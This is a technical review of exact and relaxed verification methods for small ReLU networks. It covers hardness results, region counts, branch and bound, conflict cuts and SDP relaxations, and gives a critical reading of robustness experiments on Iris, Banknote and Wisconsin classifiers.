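### What NP-completeness leaves open

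Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the term applies to the search for a counterexample. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and here the evidence is a counterexample, which takes one run of the network to check. Every other problem in NP translates into this one, so a method that always found counterexamples in time polynomial in the size of the network would solve all of them quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. A robustness proof shows that no counterexample exists, and nobody knows how to make every such proof short enough to check quickly.

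The theorem describes how the worst case grows as networks get larger, so it doesn't imply that any particular small network is hard to verify. For a network with 20 hidden neurons, a computer could solve one linear program for each of the 1,048,576 activation patterns. At a millisecond each, which is a rough guess for problems this small, that would take about 17 minutes.

The theorem also does not imply that trained networks are hard to verify, because the networks in hardness proofs are artificial. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) builds some of its networks from small groups of neurons that imitate logic. If p and q are signals between 0 and 1, then max(0, p + q) − max(0, p + q − 1) behaves like "p or q", and max(0, p + q − 1) behaves like "p and q". Enough of these groups can imitate a whole logical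 formula, and the network's output is positive for some input only if the formula has a solution. Training on flower measurements is unlikely to produce a network with a similar structure.

Froese and colleagues also point out that the standard NP-hardness proofs allow any number of inputs. These proofs therefore don't settle whether verification is easy for a network with four inputs, however many neurons it has.

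### Few inputs mean few regions

In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron switches between on and off where its weighted sum w·x + b equals zero. This boundary is a straight line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3, and in general a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. The n boundaries divide the input space into regions, and each region corresponds to one activation pattern that some input can produce.

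Three lines drawn across a sheet of paper make at most seven regions. Three neurons have eight on–off patterns, so at least one pattern is impossible whatever the weights are. To get the general formula, add the boundaries one at a time. The earlier boundaries cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The number of regions therefore grows by the number of pieces, and counting the pieces is the same problem with one dimension fewer:

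R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

The solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. This is the largest possible number of regions. It is smaller if, for example, some boundaries are parallel. When d is at least n, the sum is exactly 2ⁿ and every pattern can occur.

The next table gives this limit for the four UCI datasets, with hidden layers of 20 and 50 neurons. Another way to divide the problem is to cut the range of every input into ten parts, and the last column gives the number of boxes this produces.

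| Dataset | Inputs | Regions, 20 neurons | Regions, 50 neurons | Boxes, ten parts per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 6,196 | 251,176 | 10⁴ |
| Wisconsin Original | 9 | 431,910 | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Parkinson's | 22 | 1,048,576 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 10²² |
| Wisconsin Diagnostic | 30 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

With 20 neurons, enumerating the regions is manageable for all four datasets. At a millisecond per region, it would take about six seconds for Iris and 17 minutes for the two datasets with the most inputs. With 50 neurons, whether enumeration is possible depends on the number of inputs. It would take about four minutes for Iris, about five weeks for Wisconsin Original, and more than 8,000 years for Parkinson's.

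The number of inputs also affects how fast the limit grows with the number of neurons. Doubling the hidden layer from 20 to 40 neurons on Iris multiplies the limit by about 16, from 6,196 to 102,091. On the Diagnostic table, adding one neuron to a layer of 20 doubles the limit. An exact method can therefore handle a four-input network with many neurons, but a 30-input network has to be small.

In these formulas, d counts only the features that can vary. A query that fixes 18 of the 22 Parkinson's features and lets the other four vary is as easy, by this count, as a query that varies all four Iris features.

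### What a second hidden layer changes

Within one region of the first layer, the second layer's inputs are a linear function of the network's inputs, so the second layer's boundaries are flat there. The linear function is different in the neighbouring region, so the boundaries bend where they cross into it. The second layer can split each first-layer region into as many as R(n, d) parts, so the limit for the two layers together is the product of their separate limits.

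A single layer of 20 neurons on Iris has at most 6,196 regions. Splitting the same neurons into two layers of 10 raises the limit to 386 × 386 = 148,996, about 24 times as many. Two layers of 20 have a limit of about 38 million.

Froese and colleagues build on this count to give an algorithm that answers any verification query exactly. It begins with the whole input space as one region. For each hidden layer, it divides every existing region along the layer's boundaries, uses linear programming to discard pieces that contain no input, and stores the linear function that the network computes on each remaining piece. After the last layer, it uses a linear program to check each inequality in the property on each region. With h hidden layers, the running time is proportional to n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the network. This is polynomial when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed,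 but with two hidden layers the exponent hd is 8 for Iris and 60 for the Diagnostic table.

The product is usually a large overestimate, because most second-layer boundaries miss most first-layer regions. Li and colleagues cite a result by Hanin and Rolnick that, for networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions grows no faster than the total number of neurons raised to the power d, regardless of depth. Training can change this, but the result suggests that depth is less harmful in ordinary networks than in the worst case.

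The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so the product gives a limit of about 10³⁸ regions. No computer could enumerate the regions if there were that many. Yet by 2019 verifiers had proved most of the standard properties of these networks by bounding the outputs over large parts of the input space at once, without listing the regions.

### Cutting the inputs instead of the neurons

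A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes. In each smaller box, the inputs vary less and more neurons are stable, so a fast method such as interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input once produces 16 boxes for Iris, 512 for Wisconsin Original, about 4.2 million for Parkinson's and over a billion for the Diagnostic table.

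Branch and bound avoids most of this work, since it cuts a box only when its bounds fail to settle the query. The choice of input to cut also matters. In the worked example, both inputs lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.1 for a margin whose true minimum was 0.1. Suppose the verifier cuts only x₁:

| Part of the x₁ range | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
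|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 | proved |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | cut again |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.1 | proved |
| 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.05 | proved |

Three boxes are enough. If the verifier cuts only x₂, it never finishes, because the box next to x₂ = 0.4 still contains the full range of x₁ and its bound stays at −0.1 however thin the box becomes. A rule that always cuts the longest side, starting with x₁, finishes with four boxes.

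A poor choice of which input to cut adds little work when there are only two inputs, but with 30, a verifier can make many cuts on inputs that barely affect the margin, and each unhelpful cut doubles the remaining work. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* therefore tested a rule that estimates how much each possible cut would improve the lower bound and picks the one with the largest estimated improvement. On the ACAS Xu networks, the verifier solved 98.4% of 188 properties within an hour using this rule, and did noticeably worse with the longest-side rule.

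Reluplex, which splits neurons, had solved 79.3% after two hours. These timings are old, and the comparison was not quite even, because Reluplex used a linear programming solver that was probably slower. On a subset of 20 properties, the new verifier spent six times as long on each box as Reluplex spent on each case (1.81 seconds against 0.30). It still did better because it needed far fewer boxes than Reluplex needed cases.

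Better bounds probably mattered more than cutting inputs. A version that split neurons but used the same linear programs as the longest-side verifier performed almost as well on ACAS Xu. For images, the paper recommends splitting neurons, because estimating the effect of each cut takes a lot of computation with hundreds of inputs. The UCI tables lie between these two cases. Cutting inputs is an obvious choice for Iris, but it is less clear which approach would work better for the Diagnostic table, which has 30 features.

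### Short conflicts between neurons

Having few inputs also helps a verifier that guesses activation patterns. Li and colleagues use Benders decomposition, in which a master solver proposes a state, on or off, for every neuron. A linear program then checks whether any input in the box produces that pattern and, if so, finds the smallest margin. If no input does, the method adds a constraint, called a cut, that prevents the master solver from proposing that pattern again.

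A simple cut would forbid only the pattern that failed. For 20 neurons on four inputs, at least 1,042,380 patterns are impossible, so the solver might have to add that many cuts. A better cut forbids the part of the pattern that caused the failure. For example, if one neuron is on only when x > 0.6 and another only when x < 0.4, they can never both be on, so one cut can rule out every pattern in which they are.

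Li and colleagues derive their limit on the number of neurons such a conflict needs, one more than the number of inputs, from Helly's theorem, a 1923 result in geometry. Each neuron's state confines the input to one side of a flat boundary, and the states of earlier layers confine it to a convex region. Helly's theorem implies that if a collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have none. With two inputs, a conflict may need three neurons but never four. For example, the conditions x₁ < 0.3, x₂ < 0.3 and x₁ + x₂ > 0.7 are compatible in pairs but not all together.

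With 20 neurons in a layer and four inputs, a conflict involves at most five neurons, so each cut removes at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of the million patterns. With 22 or 30 inputs, a conflict may involve all 20 neurons, in which case the cut removes only one pattern. In deeper networks, the cut applies only while the earlier layers keep the states they had when the solver found it, because changing those states would change the later neurons' boundaries.

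To limit the number of failed guesses, Li and colleagues count the possible conflicts. A conflict consists of r neurons and a state for each, where r is at most d + 1. Since the solver never repeats a conflict it has already forbidden, a network with one hidden layer can produce at most

2C(n, 1) + 4C(n, 2) + … + 2^(d+1) C(n, d + 1)

failed guesses. For 50 neurons and four inputs, this is about 72 million, compared with about 10¹⁵ patterns, which is a real improvement. For 20 neurons and four inputs it is 583,568, only about half the number of impossible patterns. For 20 neurons and nine inputs the formula gives 320 million, over 300 times the total number of patterns, so the guarantee is useless there. It is most valuable for wide networks with few inputs, and many UCI test networks are not wide enough to benefit.

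In general, for a fixed number of inputs d and L hidden layers, the total number of iterations grows no faster than P^((L+1)d+1), where P is the number of hidden neurons. With one hidden layer the exponent is 2d + 1, which is 9 for Iris and 61 for the Diagnostic table. The earlier formula gives a smaller exponent in this case, d + 1. The general bound is larger because it multiplies the number of conflicts by the number of reachable patterns, which is unnecessary in a single-layer network because there are no earlier layers.

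Even the smaller exponent grows with the number of inputs, because the method may have to visit every pattern that can occur, and the number of patterns grows like n^d. Conflicts can also involve more neurons as inputs are added, so there are more conflicts to discover. The result limits the number of iterations but not the time each one takes. In every iteration the master solver has to find a pattern that satisfies all the cuts so far, which can be hard. Direct enumeration of the regions has a polynomial limit on its total running time, so only experiments can show whether Li and colleagues' method has an advantage.

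### What no exact method can avoid

Running time grows much faster with the number of inputs, d, when d is an exponent on the number of neurons, n, than when it only affects a multiplier. For nine inputs and 50 neurons, a method that takes 2^d × n steps would need about 25,600, while one that takes n^d steps would need about 2 × 10¹⁵. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial whose degree does not depend on d. Such an algorithm exists for the related problem of deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. It takes time (d + 1)^d times a fixed polynomial, and for four inputs (d + 1)^d is only 625.

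Verification almost certainly has no algorithm of this kind. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs even with a single hidden layer, which is the usual evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. They also proved that it is W[h]-hard with h hidden layers, and researchers believe that each higher level of this scale includes harder problems.

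The proof for one hidden layer traces the difficulty to a problem about graphs whose points are coloured with k colours. The problem is to decide whether such a graph contains k points, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. Every known method for solving it takes steeply more work as k grows. The proof builds a network with only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input encodes which point of that colour is chosen.

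For each colour, a group of neurons produces a narrow spike of height 1 wherever that colour's input matches one of its points. For each pair of colours, another group produces a spike wherever the sum of the two inputs matches a connection in the graph. The points get numbers such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, chosen so that every pair has a different sum and the sum alone identifies the connection. With four colours, the network has four inputs, as many as a classifier for irises, and produces up to four spikes for points and six for pairs. The output reaches 10 if the graph contains the required group and otherwise never exceeds 9, so a verifier that could decide whether the output always stays below 9.5 would solve the graph problem.

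The proof also gives a lower limit on running time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, is true. For any fixed number of hidden layers, the running time includes the network's size raised to a power that must grow in proportion to d, so enumerating the regions is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. An algorithm that took n^(d/3) steps would still be consistent with the theorem, and on the Diagnostic table it would be far faster than one that took n^d.

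Having few inputs does not guarantee that a network is easy to verify. Froese and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow without limit. A single-input network with one hidden layer is trivial to verify, because its n neurons cut the input line into at most n + 1 intervals, but each further layer can multiply the number of intervals. Most UCI test networks have only a few hidden layers, so the result matters for them mainly as a reason not to measure difficulty by the number of inputs alone.

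These results are consistent with a method that is fast on the networks people train, or one whose running time depends on something other than the number of inputs. For example, if only u neurons are unstable in the input box, a verifier needs to solve at most 2^u linear programs, however many inputs and neurons the network has.

### Solving time follows the unstable neurons

The UCI tables are poorly suited to measuring the effect of size, because switching from Iris to the Diagnostic table changes the data as well as the number of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* introduced PCAMNIST, a collection of problems that varies one factor at a time. The base problem has a network with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 hidden neurons, and a property that holds by a margin of 1,000. Each other problem changes one of these settings. The number of inputs ranges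 from 5 to 784, the number of layers from 2 to 7, the layer width from 10 to 100, and the margin from −10,000 to 10,000. A negative margin means the property is false.

A first layer of 25 neurons has at most 68,406 regions with 5 inputs, about 7.1 million with 10, and 33.6 million with 25. The limit then stays the same up to 784 inputs, because 25 neurons have no further activation patterns. If the amount of computation depended mainly on the number of regions, going from 5 inputs to 25 should matter much more than going from 25 to 784. The work of a verifier that cuts inputs has no such limit, because every additional input adds another direction to cut.

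The clearest measurements of what makes a query slow come from image networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified classifiers of handwritten digits with a radius of 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Before the main MILP search, their verifier computed bounds for every neuron to find the stable ones. It also dropped from the query any rival digit that it found could never have the highest score in the box. All figures in the table are averages over test images, except the total number of neurons.

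| Network | Training | Neurons | Unstable neurons | Rivals dropped, out of 9 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| Small convolutional | for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Two layers of 200 | on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
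| One layer of 500 | for provable robustness, by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |

The total number of neurons is a poor predictor of how long an exact answer takes. The network with 500 neurons was the slowest, and took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took 39 times as long as the other. Tjeng and colleagues call this two orders of magnitude, which overstates the difference. The two networks were trained differently, and the slower one had more than four times as many unstable neurons.

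Unstable neurons only partly explain the running times. The largest network had 312 and the slowest had 298, but the verifier could drop almost seven rival classes for the largest network and none for the slowest. The slowest network's average time is probably an underestimate, because the verifier stopped after 20 minutes and left about 16% of that network's test images undecided. These timings date from about 2018, so they are a poor guide to the speed of current tools. The link between unstable neurons and running time is more likely to have lasted, since verifiers based on branch and bound still have to split unstable neurons.

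Another experiment by Tjeng and colleagues supports the same explanation. They verified the faster of the two small convolutional networks again, but computed the neuron bounds for all possible images instead of only those within the radius. Fewer neurons were then provably stable. The average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the average number of cases the solver explored rose from 1.9 to 650. In the original run, the worst case for the 121 unstable neurons was 2¹²¹ patterns, but the solver did not have to explore any cases for at least half of the images.

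For a UCI network with one hidden layer, the number of unstable neurons also determines whether having few inputs helps. A neuron is unstable exactly when its boundary crosses the input box, so the box contains at most R(u, d) regions, where u is the number of unstable neurons and d is the number of inputs. If u is no larger than d, this bound is 2^u, regardless of the number of inputs. With five unstable neurons, there are at most 31 regions on Iris and 32 on the Diagnostic table. Having only four inputs helps substantially only when the box is large enough to make many neurons unstable.

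More inputs tend to make more neurons unstable, however. If a first-layer neuron receives the value z₀ at the centre of the box, it is unstable when

|z₀| < ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

Common initialization schemes make each weight roughly 1/√d in size, which keeps z₀ in a similar range whatever the number of inputs. The absolute values of the weights then sum to about √d, which is 2 for Iris and 5.5 for the Diagnostic table. A neuron with z₀ = 0.3 would become unstable at a radius of 0.15 on Iris but at 0.055 on the Diagnostic table. Training changes the weights, so these thresholds are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the same ε will usually be harder to verify on the table with more features.

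They also explain why the radius can change the difficulty of a query as much as the network does. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* deliberately varies the radius between 0.11 and 0.14 to obtain queries of graded difficulty from one digit-classification network with 1,226 ReLUs. On the UCI datasets, input scaling can have the same effect by accident. At the same ε, min–max scaling gives a much larger box than standardisation, so more neurons will generally be unstable. A verifier may therefore look slow in one paper and fast in another because the inputs were scaled differently, even with the same Iris samples, number of neurons and ε.

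## Robustness experiments on small UCI networks

Robustness experiments on small UCI networks usually report how many data points a verifier proved robust, but that number depends on choices that vary between studies. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, used Reluplex to compare Iris networks with the same architecture but different weights. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* tests an incomplete method on very deep Iris networks. Li and colleagues ran their Ising experiment on Iris and their search over activation patterns on Banknote Authentication. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* uses Marabou on a breast cancer classifier.

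| Data | Hidden layers | Input scaling | Radius | Data points | Method | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 of 25 neurons | not given, but the radius doesn't depend on it | 5, 10 and 20% of each feature's range | 30 and 150 | Reluplex | none given |
| Iris | 5, 10 or 15 | not given | 0.15 or 0.075 | probably 5 per network | semidefinite programming | 10 rounds of cuts |
| Iris, two classes | a shallow network | not given | 0.1 to 0.6 (ReLU), 0.1 to 1.0 (sigmoid) | 100 | Ising machine, MILP and others | 5 seconds for one solver |
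| Banknote | 3 of 8 neurons | min–max | 0.02 to 0.12 | 100 | search over activation patterns | none given |
| Wisconsin Diagnostic | 4 of 32 neurons | not given | none given | all inputs with certain neuron states | Marabou | 5 minutes per query |

None of these studies uses the Parkinson's data, so they don't report a robustness rate for a Parkinson's classifier or compare such a classifier with ones trained on the Iris and Wisconsin data under the same conditions.

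### How large the perturbations were

Wang and colleagues limit the change in each feature to a percentage of its range in the data, so a given radius allows the same physical change regardless of how the network's inputs are scaled. At 10%, sepal length can change by up to 0.36 cm and petal length by up to 0.59 cm in either direction. At 20%, petal length can change by up to 1.18 cm in either direction, so the box covers up to 40% of its range.

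The radii in the semidefinite-programming study are harder to interpret. A radius of 0.15 allows sepal length to change by 0.54 cm if the inputs are min–max scaled, but 0.12 cm if they are standardised.

Li and colleagues don't state the scaling for their Iris experiment either, but their results rule out min–max scaling to [0, 1]. On that scale, a box of radius 0.5 around any flower contains the point where all four inputs equal 0.5. The network assigns that point to one of its two classes, so every flower of the other class would have a counterexample. Yet the ReLU network had only 6 vulnerable flowers out of 100 at ε = 0.5 and 12 at ε = 0.6, which would be possible only if nearly all the flowers belonged to one class. The sigmoid network provides a simpler check, because with this scaling every box at ε = 1 would contain the whole dataset and all 100 flowers would be vulnerable, but only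 79 were.

The radius is therefore probably measured in centimetres or standard deviations, or on a wider scale such as −1 to 1. In centimetres, ε = 0.5 would be 5 mm for every feature. In standard deviations, it would be about 4 mm for sepal length and 9 mm for petal length.

The 100 "test" flowers probably include some that the network was trained on. If the two classes are two of the three species, the dataset contains only 100 such flowers, which would leave none for training. If the classes cover all three species, 100 test flowers would leave just 50 for training. Such overlap does not affect a comparison of solvers on the same network, but it could make the share of robust flowers higher than it would be for flowers the network had not seen.

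The Banknote experiment reports its feature scaling, so we know that ε = 0.02 is 2% of each feature's range. The text gives the network's architecture as 4-8-8-1, which would mean 16 hidden neurons, but also describes three hidden layers, 24 hidden neurons and 2²⁴ activation patterns. The results table's caption gives 4-8-8-8-1, which matches these counts and is almost certainly correct.

### Most verifiers agree on a shallow Iris network

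Li and colleagues compared two ways of solving their Ising formulation on Iris with an exact MILP solver and 12 earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and branch and bound. Each of the 15 methods counted the vulnerable flowers at six radii, and 87 of the 90 counts matched the exact answer. The incomplete methods AI2 and MaxSens each reported three vulnerable flowers instead of two at ε = 0.4, and a method called ILP reported 11 instead of 12 at ε = 0.6.

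This agreement is due more to the Iris network than to the verifiers. Li and colleagues also ran several of the same methods on a larger network trained on make_moons, a synthetic dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. At ε = 0.2, 97 of 100 points were robust, but MaxSens, which had looked almost exact on the Iris network, proved only 37 of them. At ε = 0.3, it proved 9 of 92. Even branch and bound, which is complete, found 68 robust points instead of 69 at one radius, perhaps because of a time limit or a rounding error.

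Methods can also agree on the number of counterexamples without all having proved the remaining flowers robust. On the Ising version of the Iris queries, Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver, reached its five-second limit at nearly every radius from 0.2 upwards but still reported the correct counts. It most likely found counterexamples where they existed and ran out of time on the robust flowers without finding any.

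The Ising machine has a similar limitation, because it does not guarantee that the low-energy setting it finds is the lowest. It missed one vulnerable flower on the sigmoid network. Treating "no counterexample found" as a proof would have wrongly certified that flower as robust, so the procedure as run was not sound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that matching the exact solver on these examples is an empirical result, not a guarantee. A guarantee would require the binary encoding to represent the best solution exactly, the penalties for breaking a constraint to be large enough, and the machine to find the lowest-energy setting every time.

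### Deeper Iris networks expose a weak relaxation

The semidefinite-programming study uses networks with 5, 10 and 15 hidden layers, far more than Iris needs, and reports 99% test accuracy.

Semidefinite programming treats products of neuron values as separate variables. The equation a = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a(a − z) = 0. The last condition contains the products a² and az, and becomes linear if each product has its own variable. Let the vector x hold the neuron values and the matrix X hold their products. The remaining difficulty is the constraint X = xxᵀ.

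The standard relaxation only requires X − xxᵀ to be positive semidefinite. For a single value, this means X ≥ x². It does not also require X ≤ x², so the solver can choose an X larger than the true square. The solver may then find a negative margin that no real input produces, which leaves the query unsettled.

The study's new algorithm approximates the missing condition with straight lines. For x between 0 and 1, the line X = x joins the two ends of the curve X = x², so the bound X ≤ x overestimates the square by at most 0.25. Splitting the interval at 0.5 gives two tighter bounds, X ≤ 0.5x on the left and X ≤ 1.5x − 0.5 on the right, and reduces the largest error to 0.0625.

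More dividing points make the approximation more accurate but introduce either-or choices that a convex solver can't handle directly. The algorithm therefore uses a linear program to look for one inequality that holds on every piece but excludes the solver's current solution. It adds this inequality as a cut and solves the semidefinite program again, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In each round, it looks for cuts along the combinations of neurons where the current solution violates the missing condition most.

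| Hidden layers | Radius | Dividing points | Certified by the original method | Certified with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 0.075 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 0.075 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

The relaxation is sound, so every flower it certifies is robust, apart from any numerical error in the solver. On the 10-layer network, the original method certified none of the flowers, but the new one showed that at least 80% were robust, so the original method's failures on those flowers were due to its relaxation, not the network. The study doesn't compare the results with a complete verifier, so it is unclear whether the remaining 20% were vulnerable or were robust but too hard for the new method to certify.

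Each row probably represents five flowers, because the percentages are all multiples of 20 and the study plots results for five flowers per network. If so, the improvement from 60% to 100% on the 15-layer networks is a difference of two flowers.

The paper attributes that improvement to using more dividing points, but the comparison may not be fair. The original method doesn't use dividing points, yet its gap, which measures how far the relaxation is from an exact solution, is 491.71 in one 15-layer row and 513.71 in the other. The two rows must therefore involve different networks or different flowers. The gap is also a poor guide to success. On the 10-layer network, a third method, which adds a penalty to the objective, had a smaller gap than the new algorithm (20.42 against 27.09) but certified nothing.

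The algorithm took between 143 and 166 seconds per flower on the 10-layer network, including 85 to 100 seconds to find cuts. This is a long time for a four-input classifier. The experiment is good evidence that the cuts strengthen this relaxation, but it gives no reason to prefer the method to an exact solver on Iris. The effect of depth is also hard to isolate, because the study halved the radius for the 15-layer networks on the grounds that larger networks are more sensitive to perturbations.

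### How training affects an Iris network's sensitivity

Wang and colleagues studied whether networks with the same architecture react differently to perturbations depending on where training ends. They looked for local minima of the training loss, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve. After running optimisers from many random starting points, they searched for saddle points, which lie between minima like mountain passes between valleys. They then followed the loss downhill on both sides of each saddle point and recorded any new minima. In 20 hours on a laptop, this produced 763 Iris networks with different training losses.

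They measured a network's sensitivity by how much its outputs can vary over the input box. For each of the three class scores, they found the smallest and largest possible values, then multiplied the lengths of the three intervals. To find the largest value of a score, they used Reluplex to check whether any input in the box could push the score above a candidate value. They raised the candidate if one could and lowered it if none could, until the value was accurate enough.

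Each flower requires six such searches, two for each score. Testing all 763 networks on all 150 flowers would take 686,700 searches for a single radius, and each search calls Reluplex several times. A study like this would be hard to repeat on large networks.

Networks with lower training loss tended to have less variable outputs at the 10% perturbation, the only one the paper plots results for. Wang and colleagues conclude that these networks are "possibly" more robust. This caution is justified because the size of the output range does not determine whether the predicted class can change.

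For example, doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every score. The sensitivity becomes eight times as large, but the predictions and counterexamples stay the same. Or suppose one network's three scores can each vary by 1, while another's can vary by 2, 2 and 0.01. The first network's sensitivity is 1 and the second's is only 0.04, but the two scores with wide ranges in the second network may easily change order. The first network's scores might all move together and never change order.

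Weight scale may also explain some of the relationship. The training loss included a penalty on large weights, which tend to produce large output ranges. Large weights could therefore raise both a network's loss and its sensitivity without producing more counterexamples. But larger scores can also reduce the part of the loss that measures classification error, so the net effect is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues could have tested robustness more directly by counting how many flowers keep their predicted class in each network. This would have taken two Reluplex queries per flower instead of six repeated searches, and would probably have been faster.

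Wang and colleagues used the Iris networks to check a faster way to estimate sensitivity. The estimate can be too high because it uses a linear relaxation of the ReLUs. They compared it with the value from Reluplex on about 200 of the networks. It was usually close, but far too high for a few networks around one peak in the plot.

They then added the faster estimate to the training loss for networks that classify handwritten digits. In one experiment, the share of test images for which a separate method could not rule out a counterexample fell from 96.55% to 12.62%, while the classification error rose from 0.92% to 2.26%. This supports reducing sensitivity during training, at least for that architecture, though each method had only one training run. The experiment doesn't test the original finding on Iris that minima with a lower loss are more robust.

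### Fewer failed guesses on Banknote Authentication

On the Banknote network, Li and colleagues compared two kinds of cuts to test whether short conflicts between neurons help a solver that guesses activation patterns. When a guess is impossible, a linear program can combine the network's constraints into a contradiction. The standard cut turns this combination into an inequality that excludes the guess. The new cut forbids the short conflict, which involves at most five neurons in this experiment.

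| ε | Robust samples | Guesses, standard cuts | Guesses, short conflicts | Seconds, standard cuts | Seconds, short conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 53 | 3 | 0.198 | 0.012 |
| 0.04 | 78% | 214 | 23 | 1.082 | 0.084 |
| 0.06 | 55% | 483 | 55 | 2.421 | 0.217 |
| 0.08 | 31% | 809 | 100 | 5.434 | 0.451 |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1,195 | 169 | 11.124 | 0.891 |
| 0.12 | 2% | 1,578 | 230 | 20.559 | 1.388 |

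The guesses and times are averages per sample. The results were the same with both kinds of cuts for all 100 banknotes at every radius, and none were inconclusive. The radii cover nearly the whole range from robust to vulnerable, which makes this a better test of a verifier than one where almost every point is robust.

The new cuts were faster at every radius, but their advantage in the number of guesses shrank from about 18-fold at ε = 0.02 to 7-fold at ε = 0.12.

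The overall speed-up is real, but Li and colleagues' explanation accounts for only part of it. They say that each short conflict rules out at least 2¹⁹ = 524,288 of the network's 2²⁴ patterns. This holds for conflicts in the first hidden layer, where a cut fixes at most five neurons and leaves the other 19 free. But a cut from a later layer also fixes the states of the earlier layers. A five-neuron conflict in the second layer therefore fixes 13 neurons and rules out 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns, and one in the third layer fixes 21 and rules out only 8.

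Using both kinds of cuts together reduced the number of guesses slightly further. The averages for the six radii add up to 538 guesses with both, compared with 580 for short conflicts alone and 4,332 for standard cuts alone. But the combination took 4.50 seconds, compared with 3.04 for short conflicts alone. Of the paper's two main figures, the 87.6% reduction in guesses therefore comes from the combination, while the 13.41-fold speed-up comes from short conflicts alone.

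The results table labels the guesses as calls to an Ising machine, but Gurobi produced them all. The experiment shows how many calls such a machine might need, but doesn't test its speed or reliability. It also doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary MILP solver working on the whole problem at once, so while the results show that short conflicts improve this way of splitting up the problem, they don't show that splitting it up is worthwhile for a network with 24 hidden neurons.

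### Neuron states that guarantee a diagnosis

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* replaces the usual box around a data point with the set of inputs for which certain neurons are on and certain others are off. The paper argues that a box around one data point rarely includes any other real data, whereas inputs of the same class often share neuron states even when they are far apart.

The method, called Coarsen, works on one class at a time:

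1. For each neuron, count how often it is on and off for training records of the class. If at least 95% of the records agree, that state becomes a requirement. Otherwise, the neuron is free.
2. Ask Marabou whether any input that meets all the requirements receives a different prediction. If one does, the method stops without a result.
3. Remove the requirement on one neuron and ask again. If Marabou proves that the prediction still cannot change, leave that neuron free. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, restore the requirement.
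4. Repeat step 3 for every other neuron with a requirement.

One pass is enough because removing requirements enlarges the region, so a counterexample that prevents us from removing one requirement will still be in the region after we remove others.

Consider a network like the one in the worked example, but with 0.1 added to the margin, so that m = h₂ − 2h₁ + 0.1. Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the initial requirements are that h₁ is off and h₂ is on. The margin is then at least 0.1, so the prediction cannot change. If the method drops the requirement on h₁, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample, with m = 0.5 − 2 + 0.1 = −1.4, so the method keeps that requirement. If it drops the requirement on h₂ instead, the margin is still at least 0.1. The remaining requirement, that h₁ is off, holds whenever x₁ ≤ x₂, so the guaranteed region grows from 43.75% of the input square to 50%.

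The final set of requirements is minimal in the sense that Marabou cannot prove the guarantee if any one of them is removed. A different order of neurons could still lead to a smaller set. Some requirements may also be unnecessary and remain only because Marabou reached its time limit, and the paper's results tables do not separate these from requirements that a counterexample showed to be necessary.

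The paper refers to its data only as the "Wisconsin Breast Cancer" dataset, but the results show that it is Wisconsin Diagnostic. The reported test coverage rates match whole numbers of cases if the test set has 43 cases in one class and 71 in the other, or 114 in total. This is 20% of the 569 records in Wisconsin Diagnostic, and the smaller class matches that dataset's share of malignant cases.

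| Class | Initial requirements | After Coarsen | Test cases covered initially | Test cases covered after Coarsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (probably malignant) | 102 | 31 | 35 of 43 | 41 of 43 |
| 1 (probably benign) | 93 | 32 | 57 of 71 | 67 of 71 |

About a quarter of the network's 128 hidden neurons were enough to guarantee each prediction. Coarsen made 102 calls to Marabou for class 0, which could take up to 8.5 hours with a limit of five minutes per call.

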